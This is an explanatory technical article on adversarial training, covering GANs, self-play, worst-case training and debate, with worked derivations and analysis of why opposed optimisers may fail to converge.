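# Adversarial training architectures and the problem of unbounded optimisation

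## What does it mean to train two optimisers against each other?

Most machine-learning systems learn by improving their score on a fixed measure. In adversarial training, two optimising processes train side by side, and success for one usually counts against the other. The best-known example is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces artificial images while a second learns to tell them from photographs. Other examples include programs that learn chess or Go by playing themselves, and language models that train against automated attackers. Engineers use this approach because an opponent can supply a measure that nobody knows how to write down, such as whether an image looks like a real face. The worry is that a contest may have no natural stopping point and may keep rewarding greater skill at winning.

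An optimiser is any process that searches for whatever scores best on some measure. It can be a training algorithm or a trained system that itself searches, such as a chess program. An optimiser's optimising power is how strongly it can steer towards high-scoring outcomes, given its search ability, computing time, data and means of action.

### Losses, gradients and games

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A formula that predicts a flat's rent as *a* times its floor area plus *b* has two parameters, *a* and *b*, while a large neural network has billions. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model does, such as the squared difference between the predicted rent and the actual one. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly nudging the parameters in the direction that reduces it fastest. For example, if a model has one parameter *w* and the loss is (*w*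 − 3)², gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves *w* from 0 to 0.6, then to 1.08, then to about 1.46. The steps shrink as *w* nears 3.

The remaining terms come from game theory. A zero-sum game is a contest in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as when two people play rock-paper-scissors for a pound a round. Minimax is the rule of choosing the move whose worst outcome is least bad. Arthur Samuel used this rule in the program he described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). The program picks the branch with the highest score, assuming that the opponent will always reply so as to make that score as low as possible. If one move allows replies worth 100 or −5 to the program, and another allows replies worth 7 or 3, minimax picks the second, which guarantees at least 3. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither side can gain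 by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, the players are at equilibrium when each chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal odds.

### A fixed measure and a moving one

In ordinary training, a single optimiser minimises a fixed loss. Under broad conditions, gradient descent then converges to a local minimum, a point that no small change improves. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) calls this guarantee the cornerstone of deep learning and points out that it fails when several losses interact. Each network in a GAN follows the gradient of its own loss, but that loss also depends on the other network's parameters, so every update to one network changes the gradient for the other. The combined updates need not descend any single function, so they are not guaranteed to converge, and no single number shows whether training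 is making progress.

*The Minimax Principle II*, a chapter from a Princeton course on the theory of deep learning, gives about the smallest example possible. One player adjusts *x* to lower the product *xy*, while the other adjusts *y* to raise it. The equilibrium is at (0, 0). If the players start at (1, 0) and move simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, they go to (1, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2), then (0.97, 0.299). They circle the equilibrium at a slowly growing distance, because each update multiplies the squared distance by 1.01.

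Real systems usually update the two networks in turns. Goodfellow et al. (2014), who introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, updated the discriminator (the network that judges) once for each update to the generator (the network that produces), because fitting the discriminator fully at every turn would have taken too much computation. Even with such shortcuts, the second network adds a lot of computation. *Adaptive divergence for rapid adversarial optimization* notes that adversarial training often needs significantly more computing than training a classifier of comparable design.

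One reason to train two optimisers against each other, despite the extra computation and instability, is that a fixed opponent stops being informative. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) works this out for games that follow the Elo system of chess ratings, where the chance of winning depends on the difference between two ratings. A program that trains against one weak opponent soon wins nearly every game, so further improvement hardly changes its results and the gradient fades almost to nothing. An opponent that improves at the same pace keeps the games close and the training signal strong. This benefit depends on the assumption that a player who beats the latest opponent also beats all the earlier ones, which does not hold in games like rock-paper-scissors.

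### Five kinds of opposed training

The table lists the main arrangements, and its last column shows what could in principle end each contest. In practice, training also stops when the developers run out of time or money.

| Arrangement | Who opposes whom | What earns each side its reward | What could end the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | A generator against a discriminator | Generator: artificial examples that pass as real. Discriminator: telling the artificial from the real | The artificial examples match the real data, and the discriminator can only guess |
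| Self-play | A system against current or earlier copies of itself | Both sides: winning the game | A strategy that no other strategy can beat |
| Training on worst-case inputs | An attacker that searches for troublesome inputs against the model that must handle them | Attacker: inputs that cause failures. Model: correct or safe responses | The attacker finds no more failures among the inputs the rules allow |
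| A policy against a learned judge | A system that acts or writes against a trained model that scores the result | Policy: high scores. Judge: agreement with human ratings or other data | The policy reaches the highest score the judge can give |
| Debate | Two AI systems that argue opposing sides before a judge | Both sides: persuading the judge | Neither debater can do better by arguing differently |

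Self-play has the longest record. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what the system observes. In the usual routine, described in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one agent's policy stays frozen while the other adapts to it, and then they swap roles. Agents often adapt too closely to the current opponent and lose the ability to beat old ones, so many developers train them against a pool of past versions. Whether the process ends depends on the game. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything,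 but it can cycle in games with hidden information, such as poker.

Training on worst-case inputs began with image classifiers, where the attacker alters pixels, and now extends to language models. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) train an attacker model to write harmful prompts and a defender model to answer safely while still being useful. They set this up as a non-zero-sum game, so two models can be trained against each other without one's gain having to equal the other's loss. *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries* points out that in both GANs and adversarial training, the maximising side cannot find the true worst case with limited compute, because the search problem is too hard in general. An attacker that finds no successful attack may therefore only have lacked the compute to find one.

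The learned judge fits the family least neatly, because nobody rewards it for defeating the generator. In image generators trained on users' ratings, for example, a judge model learns to predict the ratings, and the generator learns to produce images that the judge scores highly. If the judge stays frozen, this is ordinary training on a fixed measure, except that a strong enough optimiser can find the measure's errors. If developers keep retraining the judge on the generator's latest output, the system is more like a GAN. Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is closer to self-play, and *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) classifies it as self-play.

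### From checkers to GANs

Samuel's checkers program already had two learners of a sort, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its scoring formula after every move, while Beta kept one formula for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. When Alpha had lost a set number of games, usually three, the program made a large, arbitrary change to Alpha's formula in case it was stuck. After eight to ten hours of machine time, such a program could play better than its author.

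In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) gave one side the job of sorting numbers and the other the job of testing the sorters. He wanted short sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps, to put 16 numbers in order. The best known had 60 steps. Simulated evolution against randomly sampled test cases produced a network of 65 steps and tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations. Hillis then let the test cases evolve too, scoring each set by how many of its tests a network failed. The best result fell to 61 steps, and the runs showed no sign of getting stuck after tens of thousands of generations. This is good early evidence that changing the measure during a search can help, though it concerns one problem, and Hillis supplied the first 32 steps from known designs.

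Also in 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber set two neural networks against each other. One learned to predict the effects of actions, and the other earned reward by choosing actions whose effects the first predicted badly. Because random noise is always unpredictable, an agent could collect reward indefinitely by staying in front of a screen of it. In 1991 he proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead of error. That year he also introduced predictability minimisation, in which one network encodes data so that a second cannot predict any part of the code from the rest. Both schemes clearly resemble GANs. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, argues that a GAN is the 1990 scheme with a single output per round and a yes-or-no effect. Goodfellow and colleagues had distinguished GANs from predictability minimisation because,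 they said, the latter was not a minimax game. Schmidhuber argues that it was.

The GAN came out of an argument at a leaving party in Montreal in 2014. In an interview with Bauman (2025), *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, Ian Goodfellow recalls that fellow students wanted to check generated photographs against a huge list of pixel statistics, and he suggested that a second network learn what to check. They objected that training one network was hard enough. Goodfellow now calls that a fair objection and much of the reason other methods have overtaken GANs, although many image generators still use adversarial training as a component.

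### Four meanings of "unbounded"

A contest between two optimisers can be unbounded in at least four senses, and a system can be unbounded in any one of them but not the others.

An *unbounded payoff* is a score that has no maximum. The same game can have a bounded or an unbounded payoff, depending on how it is scored. If *P* is the probability that one agent beats another, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues score the game either as *P* − ½, which never exceeds one half, or as the logarithm of the odds, log(*P*/(1 − *P*)), which has no maximum. On the logarithmic scale, an agent that wins 99% of its games gets about 4.6 and one that wins 99.99% gets about 9.2, but both scales rank agents identically against a given opponent. Some GANs make a similar change by replacing the discriminator's probability with an unbounded score, and the discriminator is then called a critic. Training can still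 settle when the score is unbounded. Suppose one player controls *x* and lowers *x*² − *y*², while the other controls *y* and raises it. The payoff can take any value, but small gradient steps bring both *x* and *y* to zero, where they stay.

Training has *no resting point* when the two sides never reach a state where both stop changing. The *xy* game behaves this way, and rock-paper-scissors can too, even though its payoffs are bounded. A program that trains only against its latest version can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its predecessor each time but ending no stronger than it began.

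*Escalating ability* describes a contest in which the skill needed to win rises whenever the opponent improves. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with Go in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. Someone who plays alone, trying to surround as much territory as possible, need only line the edge of the board with stones, and then has nothing left to learn. When there is an opponent, each solution creates a new problem for the other player. Leibo and colleagues hypothesise that, under certain conditions, these problems grow steadily more complex. Ability can escalate even when payoffs are bounded. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) studies games whose payoffs all lie between −1 and 1. Within that range, a chess program can keep improving for a very long time, though not forever, because chess is finite and perfect play exists.

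A contest has *open-ended means* when a side can gain by acquiring more computation, data or influence, or by acting outside the intended game. This depends on what the system can reach, which the scoring rule does not determine. A chess program that can only output legal moves has narrow means. If the same program is given a network connection and a budget for renting servers, its means become open-ended, although the payoff for a win has not changed. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, makes a related distinction between tasks that a system can complete with a bounded amount of effort and goals that can always be fulfilled further with more effort. Winning a match is a goal of the second kind if extra computing time always adds a little to the chance of victory, even though no player can win by more than one game.

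## How does a generative adversarial network learn?

The original GAN has a bounded payoff. The payoff of the Wasserstein GAN, a later version, has no maximum unless engineers restrict the discriminator. Both versions use much the same training routine.

### One round of training

Suppose the aim is to produce photographs of faces. The generator takes a list of random numbers, called noise, and outputs an image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues set out the following routine for each round.

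1. Draw a batch of noise lists, say 64, and run each through the generator to get 64 artificial images. Early in training they look like static.
2. Draw 64 photographs from the training set.
3. Run all 128 images through the discriminator. Adjust its parameters slightly, so that its output rises on the photographs and falls on the artificial images.
4. Draw 64 new noise lists and run them through the generator, then run the results through the discriminator. Keep the discriminator's parameters fixed and adjust the generator's slightly, so that the discriminator's output on the artificial images rises.

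For step 4, the training program uses calculus to compute how a small change in a pixel would change the discriminator's output, and how a small change in a generator parameter would change that pixel. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, writes the generator's gradient as the product of these two quantities. If smoother skin would raise the discriminator's output, the update shifts the generator's parameters towards producing smoother skin.

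Step 4 uses no photographs, so the generator learns about the data only through the discriminator. In his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), Goodfellow compares this to reinforcement learning, except that the generator also receives the gradient of its reward, and the reward rule keeps changing as the discriminator learns. He adds that one could equally regard the discriminator as a teacher, because it estimates how the artificial images differ from the real ones and passes that estimate to the generator.

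### The objective and the best discriminator

The two networks pull a single number in opposite directions:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here *x* is a real example, *z* is noise, G(*z*) is the artificial example the generator makes from *z*, and D is the discriminator's output. E is the average over the real data in the first term and over the noise in the second. The logarithms are natural. The discriminator's updates raise V and the generator's lower it, so the game is zero-sum.

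To see where this leads, hold the generator fixed and ask which discriminator makes V largest. Write p_data(x) for the probability of *x* in the real data and p_g(x) for its probability in the generator's output. Each possible example *x* then contributes

p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_g(x) · log(1 − D(x))

to V. The discriminator can choose its output separately for each *x*, so it is enough to maximise this expression. Setting the derivative to zero gives p_data/D = p_g/(1 − D), and therefore

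D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

When a discriminator sees equal numbers of real and generated examples, its best output for an example *x* is the fraction of examples like *x* that are real. If a certain kind of face is twice as common in the data as in the generator's output, that fraction is 2/3.

The next step is to put this discriminator back into V. Let *m* be the average of the two distributions, (p_data + p_g)/2. The best output is then ½ · p_data/m, and one minus it is ½ · p_g/m. Each of the two averages in V contributes a log ½, and together these make −log 4. What remains is the average of log(p_data/m) over the real data plus the average of log(p_g/m) over the generator's output. Each of these is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Half their sum is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), so

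V = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data, p_g).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the generator does best against the best discriminator by reproducing the data distribution exactly. The discriminator then outputs ½ everywhere, and the value function V is −log 4 (about −1.386). Goodfellow and colleagues proved this assuming that the generator can produce any distribution. A real network can produce only some distributions, and gradient descent may not find the best of them.

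### An example with two outcomes

Suppose the data contain only two kinds of item, half A and half B, and the generator produces 90% A and 10% B. The best discriminator outputs 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.357, on A and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.833, on B. The value is

0.5 · log 0.357 + 0.5 · log 0.833 + 0.9 · log 0.643 + 0.1 · log 0.167 ≈ −1.183.

This is 0.203 above the equilibrium value of −1.386, so the JSD is about 0.102. The next table repeats the calculation for other generators, each against its own best discriminator.

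| Generator's share of A | Best output on A | Best output on B | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.357 | 0.833 | −1.183 |
| 70% | 0.417 | 0.625 | −1.344 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | −1.386 |
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.333 | −0.955 |

The last row shows what can happen when the generator moves too far at once. If the discriminator stays fixed at 0.357 and 0.833, the generator's best reply is to produce only B, which lowers V to about −2.398. This is far better for the generator than the equilibrium, but only until the discriminator adapts. V then rises to −0.955, leaving the generator worse off than when it started. For this reason, Goodfellow and colleagues warned against training the generator too much between discriminator updates. This failure is usually called mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of example. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes a GAN that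 trains on handwritten digits and produces only the digit 8.

### A bounded payoff with unbounded scores

The discriminator's payoff, V, can never exceed zero, because the logarithm of a probability is at most zero. It comes close to zero when the artificial examples look nothing like the real ones. V has no lower limit in principle, since a discriminator that is confidently wrong receives a very large negative payoff. But a discriminator can guarantee −1.386 by outputting ½ for every example, so V stays between −1.386 and zero when the discriminator plays well.

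A discriminator usually computes a score *s*, which can be any number, and converts it to the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If the generator never produces anything like a certain photograph, the ideal output for that photograph is exactly 1, which would require an infinite score. A larger score therefore always raises the payoff, but the gain soon becomes tiny. Raising *s* from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.007 to the logarithm of the probability. One remedy in Goodfellow's tutorial is to set the target for real examples at 0.9 instead of 1. The best score for that photograph is then about 2.2, and any higher score lowers the payoff.

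### Why most GANs use a different generator loss

In practice, the generator rarely trains on V itself, because it would learn slowest when its images were worst. Early in training, the discriminator can reject artificial images with near certainty, and log(1 − D) is then almost flat. Its gradient with respect to the discriminator's raw score has size D, so an image given a 1% chance of being real produces a gradient of only 0.01.

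Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead of lowering log(1 − D(G(z))). The gradient of this *non-saturating* loss has size 1 − D, which is 0.99 when D is 0.01. Both versions push the discriminator's output on artificial images upwards and have the same equilibrium. The tutorial's only stated reason for the change is to keep the gradient strong for whichever side is losing.

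The game is then no longer zero-sum, and the JSD derivation no longer describes exactly what the generator minimises. The new payoff is still bounded, since log D is also at most zero. A text-to-image system from October 2026, discussed below, still uses this form of the game.

### The Wasserstein critic

The JSD is a poor training signal when two distributions don't overlap, because it stays at its maximum, log 2. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates this with two parallel lines, one containing the real data and the other, at a distance θ, containing the generator's output. The JSD is log 2 whether θ is 0.01 or 100, so its gradient is zero and can't guide the generator towards the data. The earth mover's distance, or Wasserstein distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the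 distance it travels. For the two lines it equals θ, which makes it a better training signal because it shrinks steadily as the generator's line approaches the data.

To estimate this distance, Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a critic *f*, whose scores have no limit. The critic's payoff is its average score on real examples minus its average score on artificial ones:

E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))]

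A theorem from optimal transport shows that the largest value of this payoff is exactly the earth mover's distance, provided that the critic's scores for any two examples differ by no more than the distance between them. A function with this limit on its slope is called 1-Lipschitz.

The two-outcome example shows why the limit matters. Suppose A and B lie one unit apart and the generator still produces 90% A. A critic that scores A at 0 and B at 1 has a payoff of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. This is also the earth mover's distance, since 40% of the probability has to move one unit from A to B. Without the limit, a critic could score B at 10 for a payoff of 4. Multiplying all the scores by a constant multiplies the payoff by the same constant, so the payoff would have no maximum.

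An unlimited critic could do this however good the generator became. If the generator produced 50.1% A, a score of a million on B would give a payoff of 1,000. The payoff falls to zero for every critic only when the generator produces exactly 50% A. A critic can raise its payoff by multiplying all its scores by 1,000, but it still ranks every pair of examples as before and has learnt nothing new about them. Because its payoff can grow without bound while its skill stays the same, the unlimited critic is a poor example of the worry that competition rewards ever greater skill. The practical harm is that the generator's gradient grows with the scores, which makes its updates erratic.

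The slope limit removes the problem because it keeps the critic's payoff from exceeding the earth mover's distance, which cannot exceed the greatest distance between any two images. Arjovsky and colleagues generated pictures of bedrooms with 64 × 64 pixels and three colour channels, or 12,288 values per picture. If each value lies between 0 and 1, no two pictures are more than about 111 units apart, so the payoff cannot exceed that number either.

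The limit is hard to enforce on a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every critic parameter to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after each update, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do so. A wide range slows the critic's training, while a narrow one can make the gradient vanish. Clipping also caps the slope at some unknown number K instead of at 1, so the result is K times the distance. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) points out that clipped networks can represent only some of the functions that meet such a limit. It replaced clipping with a penalty on the critic's gradient, and most GANs now use penalties of this kind.

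In an ordinary GAN, a discriminator that is too good leaves the generator with no useful gradient, but engineers can train a Wasserstein GAN's critic as far as they like. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the critic five updates for each generator update. They reported that its payoff tracked the visual quality of the samples, which gave engineers a measure of progress that ordinary GANs had lacked. Their claim that a fully trained critic makes mode collapse impossible is harder to rely on, since nobody fully trains a critic in practice. In a later test with 1,000 kinds of image, a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty produced 959 of them.

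A discriminator's reward can have an upper limit even when its scores do not. The least-squares GAN, which *Generative Models* also describes, lets the discriminator output any number but penalises the squared distance from a target, such as 1 for real examples and 0 for artificial ones. A score of 1,000 on a real example would therefore receive a very large penalty.

### R3GAN and the return of the plain GAN

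By the early 2020s, most image generation had moved to diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps. *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) says GANs lost ground because their training was unstable and hard to scale. GANs kept the clear advantage of making an image in a single pass through the network, while a diffusion model may need hundreds.

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, argued that GANs' problems came mostly from poor loss functions and outdated network designs. Their model, R3GAN, uses a *relativistic* loss, which depends on the difference between the discriminator's scores for a real image and an artificial one. In an ordinary GAN, the generator can lower its loss by moving all its images just across a single boundary between real and artificial. Comparing each artificial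 image with a real one removes that shortcut. R3GAN also adds gradient penalties on real and artificial images.

Huang and colleagues tested the loss on the same 1,000 kinds of image, using StackedMNIST, a dataset that combines handwritten digits. A small network trained with the ordinary loss produced 693 kinds, while the same network with the same penalties produced all 1,000 when trained with the relativistic loss. They then stripped StyleGAN2, a leading older GAN, of its tricks and rebuilt it with modern components. On 256-pixel faces, removing the tricks worsened the score from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss improved it only to 11.65, and the modern components brought it down to 7.05. Most of the gain in this comparison came from the network design, although Huang and colleagues say that the stable loss made the redesign possible.

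These scores are Fréchet Inception Distances (FIDs), which compare the features that a pretrained image classifier extracts from real and generated images. Lower is better. The table gives R3GAN's final scores after longer training. It leaves out rival GANs that use a pretrained classifier inside the discriminator, because such a classifier can lower the FID without making the images look better.

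| Images | R3GAN | Best earlier GAN compared | Best diffusion model compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 256 pixels | 2.75 | 3.78 | 4.98 |
| Faces, 64 pixels | 1.95 | 2.52 | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | 1.96 | 2.42 | 2.48 |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels | 1.27 | 12.3 | 2.87 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 2.09 | 4.06 | 2.23 |

R3GAN needs one pass per image, while the diffusion models in the last column need between 35 and 1,000. Its images are about as varied as those of diffusion models, or slightly less so. Huang and colleagues did not test it on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

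In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) scaled up GANs by building both networks from transformers, the design behind large language models. Enlarging the networks made training diverge, so they lowered the learning rate in proportion to the width. Their largest model generated 256-pixel ImageNet images in one pass and reached an FID of 2.18 (lower is better) after 60 epochs of training. The best one-pass diffusion-type model in their comparison scored 3.43 after 240 epochs.

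Lin and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to the objective, which determines what images the generator should produce but not which noise should lead to which image. In the two-outcome example, half of the noise must map to A, but any half will do, so the generator can keep drifting from one arrangement to another. They added a loss, weaker as training goes on, that keeps each output close to its input noise. Their transformer GAN diverged at every setting they tried without this loss. When they included it, their standard model reached an FID of 2.38, and a version with 112 layers reached 1.94. The discriminator's scores could also drift without limit, because a relativistic loss depends only on differences between scores and stays the same if 1,000 is added to every score. They used a small penalty to hold the scores near zero.

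GANs do not hold the current FID records on 256-pixel ImageNet. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (May 2026) reported an FID of 1.29 in one pass, without a discriminator. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (September 2026) reported 1.11 in a few passes. Training two networks against each other is now one of several ways to get a fast image generator.

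### Adversarial losses as a component

In 2026, adversarial training is more common as a finishing stage for other models. Engineers often speed up a diffusion model by distillation, which means training a *student* to do in one or a few steps what the original does in many. A student that simply copies the original's outputs tends to produce slightly blurry pictures. A discriminator can penalise the blur, because blur makes artificial images easy to tell from real ones.

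*One-Forcing* (2026) traces this approach from one-step image generators in 2024 to video generators fast enough for live streaming. *VDOT++* (2026), another fast video system, adds a relativistic loss because its main training method leaves texture flaws. *AgentGarten* (2026) uses R3GAN's loss to train a renderer that has to match the geometry of a scene. Some projects add a discriminator without cutting the number of steps. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) starts from a fully trained diffusion model and continues training with the adversarial loss added to the original loss, and *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) reports better ImageNet pictures from a similar extra stage. *AdvDMD* (2026) uses the discriminator as the reward model in reinforcement learning, so the discriminator is a learned judge in the sense of the previous section.

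GANs are also still used outside picture generation. *RAF* (2026) applies a relativistic loss to GANs that synthesise speech. In medicine, *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, 2026) reviewed 160 studies of artificial medical images and found that 119 used GANs. The studies date from 2020 onwards, so the figure partly reflects practice before diffusion models became more common. Adding artificial images to real ones raised the accuracy of diagnostic classifiers by a median of 4.3%, but models trained on artificial images alone generally did worse than those trained on real ones.

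Most of these distillation systems use the adversarial loss to assist another loss, but in *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) used it alone. They trained a one-step version of SDXL, a widely used text-to-image diffusion model, against a discriminator that processes images through a frozen, pretrained image network. The one-step model scored an FID of 11.03 on a standard set of captioned photographs, better than the original many-step model. This score is not comparable with R3GAN's, which was measured on different images. The one-step model also matched the best score of DMD2, a leading distillation method, with about a ninth of the computing time.

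ROAD randomly mixes the pretrained network's features before passing them to the discriminator, so that the discriminator cannot rely on a few prominent ones. Earlier systems drew this mixing once and kept it. When Li and colleagues did the same, the pictures improved quickly and then slowly got worse, although the discriminator still confidently separated real from artificial images. They suspected that the generator and discriminator had adapted to that particular mixing, and tested this in two ways. First, they swapped in a new random mixing, and the gap between the discriminator's scores for real and artificial images fell from about 5 to about 0. This is weak evidence, since almost any network would fail if its inputs were scrambled. The second test is more convincing. They trained new, simple classifiers to tell real images from artificial ones, and these did worse under the old mixing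 than under a new one. The generator had removed more of the flaws that showed up under the old mixing than of those that did not. Redrawing the mixing every 5,000 steps kept the pictures improving.

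## Does training two opposed networks ever settle?

ROAD's two networks kept changing for thousands of steps while the pictures got worse. Whether such a pair can settle depends on whether its game has an equilibrium, whether gradient training reaches it, and whether any method could find it in a reasonable time. A game can meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, the game *xy* from the first section has an equilibrium that is easy to find by hand, but ordinary gradient training moves away from it.

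### Games with no equilibrium

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives a simple game that has no equilibrium. One player chooses *x* between 0 and 1 to minimise (*x* − *y*)², and the other chooses *y* in the same range to maximise it. The *x* player gains by matching *y* whenever the two numbers differ, but once they are equal, the *y* player gains by moving away.

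GANs can have the same problem. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that their game has an equilibrium, but they assumed a generator that can produce any distribution. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) examines GANs without that assumption. If the generator can match the data exactly, all the main kinds of GAN have an equilibrium in which the discriminator gives every example the same score. Farnia and Ozdaglar consider this equilibrium of little interest, because a generator that exactly matches a finite training set has only memorised it.

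A GAN can provably have no equilibrium when its generator cannot match the data. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation above 1, while the generator is linear and cannot produce a standard deviation above 1. The original GAN then has no equilibrium if its discriminator can be any function, and neither does a one-dimensional Wasserstein GAN.

In the Wasserstein case, suppose the data are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and the generator can choose any centre but no standard deviation above 1. Against a critic that always adapts, the generator's best choice is a centre of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The data are then more spread out than the artificial examples, so the best critic scores each example by its distance from 0. But if that critic stays fixed, the generator can raise its scores without limit by moving its centre further from 0.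 The critic then gains by changing its scores, so the two networks never settle.

If the data are instead narrower than anything the generator can produce, an equilibrium exists. The best critic gives its highest score at 0, and the generator does best by staying there.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested whether trained GANs were at an equilibrium, where the generator cannot lower its loss while the discriminator stays fixed. They trained three kinds of GAN on handwritten digits and on celebrity faces for 200,000 generator updates, then froze each discriminator and trained its generator for another 10,000 steps. In all six cases the loss fell quickly and the pictures became much worse, so the good pictures had depended on a discriminator that kept updating.

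They proposed a weaker kind of equilibrium, the *proximal equilibrium*, which lets the discriminator adjust a little before the generator's move is judged. They proved that Wasserstein GANs have such equilibria under certain conditions on the best critics. When they repeated the freezing test with this adjustment allowed, the pictures kept their quality. Building the adjustment into training also raised the Inception Score, a measure of picture quality where higher is better, by 0.4 to 1.7 points in all four comparisons on CIFAR-10.

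### Circling in the game *xy*

In the game *xy*, where one player lowers the product and the other raises it, a simultaneous update with a step size of η replaces *x* with *x* − η*y* and *y* with *y* + η*x*. The new squared distance from the equilibrium at (0, 0) is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

The cross terms cancel, so every step multiplies the players' distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²), where η is the step size, regardless of their position. For a step size of 0.1, the factor is √1.01, or about 1.005, so the distance grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. A smaller step size only slows the growth.

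If the players take turns, the *y* player responds to the new value of *x*. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) proved in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that the players then stay within bounds but do not converge. This is because alternating updates keep x² − ηxy + y² constant, which confines the players to an ellipse. From (1, 0), with a step size of 0.1, they go round it about once every 63 steps. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) found in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* the same bounded cycling when both sides of a zero-sum game use alternating gradient descent.

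The game has an equilibrium, so the failure must come from the update rule. Other rules that use the same gradients do converge to (0, 0). The *extragradient* method takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, then uses them to take the real step from the starting point. From (1, 0), the trial step leads to (1, 0.1) and the real step to (0.99, 0.1), which is slightly closer to the equilibrium. Each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴. *Optimistic* updates avoid the second gradient calculation by estimating the next gradient as twice the current one minus the previous one.

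In *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, Shugart and Altschuler (2025) kept the plain update rule and changed only the step sizes. Each player sometimes steps in the wrong direction, but the two do so at different times. From (1, 0), the first step leads to (1, −0.1) and the second to (0.99, 0). They also proved that the plain rule converges on this game only if the step sizes vary over time, differ between the players and are sometimes negative, a combination that no ordinary schedule has.

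| Update rule, with steps of size 0.1 | Distance from equilibrium after 1,000 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | about 145 |
| Alternating | between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Extragradient | about 0.007 |
| Optimistic | about 0.006 |
| Simultaneous, with some negative steps | about 0.007 |

Another option is to let alternating players circle and average all their positions. After 1,000 steps, this average lies within about 0.02 of the equilibrium. Averaging is less certain to help a real GAN, because averaging the parameters of two good networks may not produce a good network. Shugart and Altschuler dismiss such averages as nonsensical models, but other researchers report that averaging works well in practice.

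### The smallest GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same circling in a GAN with one parameter per network, which they called the Dirac-GAN. Every real example is the number 0. The generator always outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator multiplies its input by a slope ψ to get a score. With the original GAN loss, the generator lowers and the discriminator raises

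−log(1 + e^(−θψ)) − log 2.

Near zero, this is a constant plus ½θψ, so the Dirac-GAN behaves like the game *xy*. Its only equilibrium is at θ = ψ = 0. Simultaneous updates move away from it at every step, whatever the learning rate, while alternating updates followed stable cycles in Mescheder and colleagues' experiments.

In this small model, the networks don't settle because the generator's output keeps overshooting the data, which is at 0. When the output is above 0, the discriminator's slope pushes it down and keeps getting steeper. The slope is steepest when the output reaches 0, so the output continues past it. The output turns back only after the slope reverses, and then it overshoots in the other direction. Even a generator that starts exactly on the data moves off it unless the discriminator is flat.

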